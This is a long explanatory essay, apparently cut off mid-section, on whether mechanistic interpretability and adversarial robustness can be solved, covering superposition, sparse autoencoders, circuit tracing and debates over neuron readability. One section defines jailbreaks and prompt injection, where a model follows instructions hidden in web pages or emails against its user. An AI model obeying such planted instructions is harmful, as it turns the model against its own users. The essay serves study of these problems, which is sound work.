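# Are interpretability and adversarial robustness solvable engineering problems, or do they show limits on understanding AI?

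## What are the two problems, and what would it mean to solve them?

Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to behave correctly on inputs that an opponent has chosen to make it fail, and the term also refers to research on achieving this. Neither field has achieved its goal, and people in both disagree about whether more of the same work would be enough.

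### How a network comes to exist

An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. The builders of a neural network write a calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure for adjusting them. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, such as a sentence without its last word, and compares the output with the right answer. It works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, moves each weight a little in the better direction, and goes on to the next example. After enough rounds, the network completes sentences well, though nobody has decided what any particular weight should be.

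Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he acknowledges that these systems are "grown more than they are built", repeating a saying of Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field.

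The builders of a network can print every weight, record every intermediate number the network produces on a given input, change any of those numbers and run the calculation again. This is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the builders lack an explanation of what the numbers mean. A weight of 0.37 has no label describing its purpose, and its effect depends on all the other numbers that enter the same sum.

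### The parts of a network

In an example from Amodei, someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin".

The smallest part of the model is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a single number. In a common design, the output is the sum itself, or zero if the sum is negative. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and 3, the neuron outputs 4. If the second weight were −3, the sum would be −2 and the neuron would output 0. This output is called the neuron's activation on the input, and researchers use the same word for the list of outputs from a group of neurons. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the layers before it.

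Most language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, and this list is the start of the residual stream, a running list that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the list at the end of the question can pick up something about Dallas. Then a block of neurons works on each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the arithmetic is:

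*stream after a layer = stream before it + what attention adds + what the neurons add*

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Researchers can therefore examine what each layer contributed, and Barez and colleagues give this as one reason transformers suit this kind of analysis.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Suppose the stream had only two entries and the direction for "Texas" were (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is found by multiplying each entry of the stream by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results. A stream of (3, 4) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so Texas is strongly present. A stream of (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so Texas is absent even though both entries are large. Neither entry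 alone shows whether the feature is present. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. Amodei describes how Anthropic's researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit is a part of the network, including its connections, that carries out an identifiable step of computation. In the Dallas example, the feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. If this account is right, the model reached its answer by way of the state rather than by completing a memorised phrase. The answer alone is not enough to establish this, because two models can produce the same outputs through different computations.

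Single neurons are often harder to interpret than this example suggests. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Much recent work uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these features.

### Where the two projects began

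Attacks on learning systems are older than deep networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces them to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, one including Christian Szegedy and the other Battista Biggio, independently found an effective general way to construct attacks by solving an optimisation problem.

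Szegedy's group studied deep networks that sort pictures into categories. They searched for the smallest overall change to a picture's pixels that would make a network give a wrong answer they had chosen, and found changes too small for a person to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong.

This result was strange because the networks did well on new photographs, so one would expect them to still classify a familiar photograph correctly after an invisible change. Stranger still, a picture altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples, and argued that the cause was networks' largely linear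 response to their inputs.

The 2013 paper by Szegedy's group also found that, in the upper layers, individual neurons seemed to carry no more meaning than random mixtures of neurons. This finding about interpretability gets less attention. A team at the AI company OpenAI was more hopeful in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). They observed that most work on interpretability looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed to do what biologists had done with the microscope and study single neurons and weights, even if tracing them took thousands of hours.

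"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims that it calls speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. By the paper's own account, the evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal. It was mostly a few simple visual features that appeared in several image models.

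Their best case was a family of neurons they named curve detectors, in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Each responds to a curved edge at a particular angle. When the researchers generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, they got curves. When they rotated photographs that excited it, its activation faded and the detector for the next angle became more active. The weights also fit this interpretation. Each detector received positive weights from cruder curve detectors, arranged along the arc it responded to, and negative weights from detectors for the opposing orientation. The researchers could even set all the weights by hand, from their understanding alone, and get detectors that behaved much like the originals.

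It is hard to ask for much better evidence about a single neuron. Even so, Olah and colleagues granted that some rare input of another kind might also excite the curve detectors, and that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. These gaps are tolerable for someone who wants to know what the network usually does, but less so for someone defending it against an opponent, because the opponent will look for the rare input.

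The larger hope in *Zoom In* was that, with enough effort, claims about a model's behaviour could be broken down into claims about circuits. These are small enough to test, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In 2020 this was still only a hope. Olah and colleagues compared their field to a science that has not yet agreed on what it studies or how to judge its findings, and they quoted Ian Goodfellow, the 2014 paper's first author: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

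### What an attacker may do

Robustness had a definition early on because researchers wrote down threat models, which specify what an attacker may change, what they know and what counts as success. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including any defences, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its workings and may only be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it when they want to know how a system holds up in the worst case.

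A standard threat model for images lets the attacker change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker succeeds if the network misclassifies the picture. Other threat models suit other situations. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition in which the attacker cannot change the pixels directly but can print and wear patterned glasses frames.

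Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, an essay on attacks against language models, why this arrangement did not carry over to text. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so there has to be some limit on the change. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog is not an interesting attack. With a chatbot, the developer wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may type. Researchers almost always let the attacker use any text.

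Two kinds of attack on language models matter most here. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email, against its user's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly and call this version indirect. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, which becomes more dangerous as the model can do more on the user's behalf, such as sending messages.

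### What would count as solved

People who disagree about whether interpretability is solvable often mean different things by solving it. The most modest goal is to build tools that help with specific tasks, such as spotting a particular fault in a model before release. Barez and colleagues call research with this aim pragmatic, and it does not require anyone to understand the whole network. Amodei's target is a demanding version of this goal. He wants something like a medical scan for AI, and he gave Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A scan that missed one problem in ten would still meet that goal.

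Ambitious interpretability aims for a faithful account of every mechanism that matters to how the network works. The goal of *Zoom In* was closer to this. Current methods do not achieve it because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an analysis may find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others.

A guarantee is a statement about behaviour that has to hold even on inputs nobody has tried, for instance that a model will never send a user's password to a stranger. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, which Barez and colleagues give as a reason to study the model's internals. They also warn that even after researchers find a mechanism and confirm it by experiment, they may not be able to control the behaviour reliably.

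Whether robustness counts as solved also depends largely on what kind of success is meant. A developer may be content with a low failure rate, but a rate measured on ordinary users' requests is a poor guide to what happens when someone chooses requests to cause failure. Even a rate measured on attacks can mislead. If each attempt succeeds one time in 10,000, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Rando and colleagues make the same distinction between average-case and worst-case security, and think that what progress there has been with language models has come mainly in the average case.

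Making attacks difficult is a more realistic standard for many purposes. Safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and they are useful even though a patient burglar could eventually open them. The weakness of this standard for AI is that a newly published method can suddenly make attacks easier, and one successful attack may be too many if the harm is large.

The strictest standard is no failures at all within a defined set of inputs. Researchers say a model has certified robustness when a mathematical proof guarantees that it meets this standard. The proof has to cover every input in the set at once, because there are too many to test one by one. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may move each by up to 8 steps either way, each number has up to 17 options, which makes roughly 10^3,780 possible pictures. The guarantee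 doesn't cover inputs outside the set, so Rando and colleagues treat robustness to small pixel changes as necessary for real security but not sufficient.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Whichever of these standards one picks, there are different reasons why a project might fall short of it, and they call for different responses.

With some obstacles, the method works in principle, but applying it in full takes more computing or labour than anyone has put in. Amodei reports, for example, that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

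Other obstacles are mathematical, meaning that a theorem shows a task to be hard or impossible under stated assumptions. For example, deciding whether any input within a given range makes a network of simple neurons break a stated rule is an NP-complete problem. No method can do this quickly for every such network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Some goals are also too poorly defined for anyone to say what reaching them would involve. A researcher can check whether a prompt injection made a model send an email, for example. But a jailbreak usually counts as successful if the model's output is "harmful", a term that Rando and colleagues point out has no formal definition, and researchers commonly use another language model to decide whether it applies.

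## How do researchers take a network apart, and how much do they recover?

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fullest accounts of a trained network, though a very small one. Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network quickly memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. This meant that the weights now contained some general method of adding, and Nanda and colleagues set out to find it.

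### Addition on a circle

The method they found uses trigonometry. The network's first weights turn each number *a* into a position on a circle, which they store as the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*. Here *w* is some whole number *k* of 113ths of a full turn. Attention and the neurons then combine the positions of the two numbers, using an identity taught in school:

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

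A similar identity gives the sine. Together, the cosine and sine describe the point you reach by turning through the angle for *a* and then the angle for *b*. For each possible answer *c* from 0 to 112, the output weights turn this point back by the angle for *c*, which gives *cos(w(a + b − c))*. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer.

One circle would be enough in theory, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

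Many formulas can imitate a network's outputs, so Nanda and colleagues also tested theirs by editing the network and measuring the change in its loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single circle explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five circles cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

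The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues see progress that accuracy scores had hidden. They measured how much of the network's performance came from the circles and found that the general method grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy on those pairs jumped afterwards, as the memorised answers faded from the weights.

This is among the best results in the field, though 79 neurons fit the formula less well, and it took a great deal of manual work on a network that does one thing. Other small networks trained on the same task do not all work the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that networks without attention used far more frequencies, and that changing the training settings produced different circuits. The paper itself looks for a common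 algorithm at a more abstract level.

Success also depends on the analyst choosing the right mathematics. When researchers studied networks that multiply in the same clock arithmetic, they found a jumble of frequencies and suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. Waves suited to multiplication gave a simple picture, because the network was using a kind of logarithm to turn multiplication into addition. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3 to the power 2, and 6 is 3 to the power 3. Adding the powers gives 3 to the power 5, which is 5 on this clock. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate formulas for how a chatbot answers a question about contract law.

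### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious units to study in a language model, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so you learn little from knowing that it is active. For several years, most of the field considered polysemanticity its main obstacle and superposition the likely cause, though some researchers claimed in 2026 that neurons can be understood without special tools.

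A simple example of superposition is a network that stores three features in two numbers. The features have directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, the stored pair is (1, 0). To read off a feature, the network multiplies each stored number by the matching entry in that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The −0.5 readings are interference, since B and C are absent and should read 0. A neuron that outputs zero for negative sums removes them, so the network recovers A perfectly.

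The readings are wrong when features occur together. With A and B both present, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength. With all three present, the directions cancel and the pair is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present.

So the arrangement is worthwhile only if features are rarely present together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses probability to explain why. If two unrelated features each occur once in a thousand inputs, both are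 present only once in a million, while exactly one is present about twice in a thousand, which a network can handle.

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A large model could therefore hold far more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of their toy networks' behaviour carried over to real ones.

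Anthropic's researchers tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still came out polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, for an average loss of 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that it was better to train the model as usual and separate its features afterwards.

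### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder does this separating. It takes a list of activations *x*, rewrites it as a list of feature strengths *f*, and uses those to rebuild an approximation *x̂* of the original:

*f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)*

*x̂ = Df + b*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and the whole set of columns is called the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss with two parts:

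*loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)*

The first part rewards accurate rebuilding. The second charges for every feature in use, and the researcher sets the price λ.

If the dictionary consists of the three directions A, B and C from before, the constants are zero and *x* is (2, 0), then strength 2 on A rebuilds *x* exactly. So does strength 3 on A with 1 each on B and C, because B and C together cancel one unit of A. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first combination and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also teaches the autoencoder to understate every feature, because reporting A at 1.95 instead of 2 gives a total loss of 0.1975, slightly less than the 0.2 for the correct value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty and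 keeping only the largest few strengths for each input.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained it on 8 billion lists of activations and studied 4,096 of the resulting features in detail. Most seemed to have a single recognisable meaning, which was an improvement on the neurons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later built a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4.

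But a feature that looks meaningful can be misinterpreted. Gao and colleagues describe one that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature responded to "stop" in general. That explanation covered every case in which the feature was active, but also many in which it wasn't, and the method barely penalized it for those.

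### What goes missing

Researchers can directly test how much an autoencoder has missed. They run the model up to some layer, replace the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, and then run the remaining layers. If the autoencoder had captured everything that matters, the model would predict the next word as well as before.

Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4. With the rebuilt activations in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. On an older measure, the same dictionary scored 98.2%. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because of how prediction loss behaves.

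The loss here is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%. Even a small difference like this can take a lot of computing to achieve, because models learn the easy words early and later gains come from rare and difficult ones. Suppose lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes ten times as much computing. Then an autoencoder that raises it back to 2.2 has undone the benefit of nine tenths of the computing used in training.

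The older measure, called loss recovered, compares the rise in loss with the rise when researchers wipe out the activations, which might send the loss to 13. A rise from 2.0 to 2.2 is tiny next to a rise of 11, so the autoencoder scores (13 − 2.2) / (13 − 2), or 98%. Even an autoencoder that raised the loss to 3 would score 91%.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued in an online post that scores like these had misled many people outside the field. He guessed that most autoencoders kept between 1% and 10% of the original model's effective compute, or less. He also pointed out that the figures came from inserting an autoencoder at one layer. Following a computation through the whole model requires several autoencoders, and their errors may add up.

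The 10% figure does not mean that the dictionary contains 10% of GPT-4's features. Bushnaq notes that a dictionary could miss half the features, or nine tenths of them, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. A good score would not prove understanding either, because a large enough dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible list of activations and so rebuild them all perfectly without explaining anything. Still, a poor score is a problem for anyone who hopes to read everything important from the dictionary.

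A bigger dictionary would partly fix the problem. Gao and colleagues found that the rebuilding error fell in a regular way as dictionaries grew, but their curves fitted much better when they assumed that some error would remain at any size. They weren't sure why, and suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a short list of features does not capture. They also found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead proposes adjusting the model to suit the autoencoder, though the researcher is then explaining a slightly different model.

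### Tracing one answer

A dictionary lists a network's parts but doesn't show how they work together. Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to show this for one prompt at a time.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) begins by training a replacement for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing the activations it receives, it predicts the neurons' outputs from their inputs, so it can stand in for them. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer test model, the version with the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded words that the original predicted easily or incorrectly.

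That is too inaccurate to explain particular answers, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine where in the text each position gets its information. The corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly. The researchers then draw an arrow from each feature to the later ones it affects. The size of the arrow is the feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, so a feature at strength 3 with a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by a fifth.

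The Dallas example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin". Besides the path through Texas, the graph had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin and a group of features that favour naming a capital.

These findings described the replacement model, so the researchers then changed activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "name a capital" features mostly unchanged, and made the model give other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a phrase about Dallas.

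Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published came from those successes. Even in these cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The error nodes have no interpretation. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it there. They warn that checking a model for danger with this method and finding nothing should be only slightly reassuring.

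### Other ways to divide a network

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in November 2025, are another attempt to train a model to be readable from the start. The earlier attempts at Anthropic limited how many neurons were active. OpenAI instead limited the connections between neurons by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who also led the GPT-4 autoencoder work, compares the sparse models' circuits with an earlier one. In 2022, researchers explained how a small ordinary model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads (the units that carry out attention), each with 64 channels, and left out the neurons. In the sparse models, a behaviour of similar complexity needs about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person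 can often understand the whole circuit in a day. To check a circuit, the team fixed everything outside it at its average value across general training text and confirmed that the model still showed the behaviour.

The drawback is that these are new models, built to be studied. Gao does not expect the method to scale to the most advanced models, though he hopes parts of it will work on existing ones. He proposes a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, as a reachable goal for the field. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao adds that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests his field can devise.

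Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses a method called parameter decomposition to split a network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the originals. The pieces are chosen so that only a few matter on any given input, and the rest can be switched off without changing the output. An advantage over autoencoders is that the method breaks down the weights themselves, rather than the activations they produce. In 2025 Goodfire's researchers used it to recover the known mechanisms of toy networks. Toy networks are a fair first test because their mechanisms are known in advance, but the results leave open how well the method works on models whose mechanisms are unknown. Gao calls the approach promising.

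Anthropic's most recent method gives up on listing everything and looks for the part of a model's activity that it could put into words. The Jacobian lens, which the company presented in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts with a simple question about cause and effect. If you nudge the residual stream at a middle layer, how does the stream at the final layer move? The answer for one prompt is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in the text:

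*J = average of (change in final stream ÷ change in stream at this layer)*

To rank the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, researchers multiply the activation by *J* and then apply the model's usual step for turning its final stream into words. The averaging picks out what an activation generally leads to, rather than its effect in one sentence.

The words can reveal intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. When a larger model was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of the list was 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. On 50 prompts that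 needed an unspoken intermediate step, a swap changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in the two larger models and 54% in the smallest.

J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that a short list of these word directions can rebuild. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but it seems to matter more for reasoning than its size suggests. In another test, they found the direction that represented an intermediate step and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping only the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when they stopped the change from leaking back into the J-space.

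Much of what a model does doesn't show up in the lens, though. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In this experiment, the lens didn't pick up whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish. The lens also works poorly for ideas that take more than one word or word-piece to express, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

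### Are these tools useful?

A tool can be useful even if it misses most of a network, so a fair test is whether it does some job better than a simpler tool. Researchers usually compare it with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. To build a probe, a researcher collects examples with and without the property and finds the direction in activation space that best separates them.

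Gao and colleagues began testing this with 61 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text was positive in tone. The best single entry in the dictionary did better than the best single number in the raw stream. This is a weak comparison, because nobody expects one number in the stream to mean much by itself. A probe would be a stronger one, since it can draw on all the numbers at once.

Google DeepMind's researchers made the harder comparison in March 2025 and found that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders. The result mattered because the team had put a lot of work into autoencoders, and it helped change the group's strategy. It is not very surprising, though, because a probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect, while an autoencoder builds its dictionary without reference to any particular use and loses some information in the process.

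A probe can't find a property that nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues, arguing for their own method, write that a simple tool such as a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis about a model, but that coming up with the hypothesis is often the hardest part. On this view, the newer tools should be judged on open-ended investigation, where the investigator does not know what is wrong with a model or whether anything is.

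A 2026 study tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. In principle, an investigator could ask an oracle what the other model is hiding. The study gave activation oracles to automated investigators, AI agents that examine other models, and found no clear gain over investigators without them.

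## Are individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had concluded that a network's own neurons were too muddled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, helped the field reach that conclusion but rejected it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons are readable as they are and that the field, Cammarata included, misread the evidence against them. If he is right, the apparent limit on understanding came mostly from faults in researchers' tools, and partly from flaws in old network designs.

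Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the nearly 26,000-word essay, and a researcher there called it a "major moment in scientific history", according to *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026). Admirers hoped that reading a model's thinking would let people work out why AI agents misbehave and stop them. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

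### Cats, cars and dogs

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier that also contains the curve detectors. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which both have.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team reached this view. Researchers used to find out what a neuron detects by generating the picture that excited it most. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the generated pictures picked up whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to excite the neuron, and people mistook the neuron for an animal detector. The team changed the procedure to keep the generated pictures closer to the way real photographs excite the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it. Foxes' pointed faces,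 jets of flame and the V of water from a fireboat excite this neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

*Zoom In* took its example of superposition from a different part of the network. A car detector in one layer sent its signal into a set of dog neurons in the next, and Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". By Leiphone's account, the "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera squarely and look the same on both sides, which helps in recognising both cars and dogs. This correction matters more than the one about the V shape because this was the only such circuit the researchers showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

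Cammarata also trained new networks, because correcting two old examples doesn't show how common real packing is. In the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. He retrained it with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars, but they did not pack unrelated things together.

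The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network will pack features together when it runs short of neurons, so the team also created a shortage. According to Leiphone, they cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, and one of them covered curves that ten separate detectors had previously divided up by angle. This is good evidence against packing in that layer, but a layer full of rare features would be a harder test. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed features together only when the features were rare, and curves appear in most photographs.

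Some neurons do respond to an odd assortment of things, and Cammarata explains most of these neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first learns to respond to one thing, then to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

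This kind of explanation is hard to trust because a patient person can find a chain of sensible steps between almost any two things. Leiphone's example links yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli through dogs in flower fields. The theory is more convincing when researchers watch a neuron branching during training, as Cammarata says he has done, than when they reconstruct its history afterward. Even someone who knows the right history still has to find out whether the neuron in the finished network fired for the flower or the broccoli.

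### Counting readable neurons

In many recent language models, neurons are a little more complicated than the ones described so far. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, each has two lists of input weights, so it computes two sums, and one of them acts as a gate:

*activation = SiLU(gate sum) × input sum*

SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and shrinks a large negative number almost to zero. With a gate sum of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the input sum is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. With a gate sum of −3, the activation is close to zero in both cases. A neuron can therefore fire strongly in a positive or a negative direction. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles and study them separately.

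Cammarata's team audited Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, when Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the improvement both to better tools and to changes in the models.

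Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is imprecise. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds faintly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some errors made neurons look less readable than they are. One tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it used only the text before each activation, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Among neurons that the team examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted, though these samples were small. Cammarata says he kept an overall score in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

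### Switching off the weak activations

In November, Goodfire published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in each layer of such a model come in groups called experts, and a component called a router picks a few experts for each word-piece.

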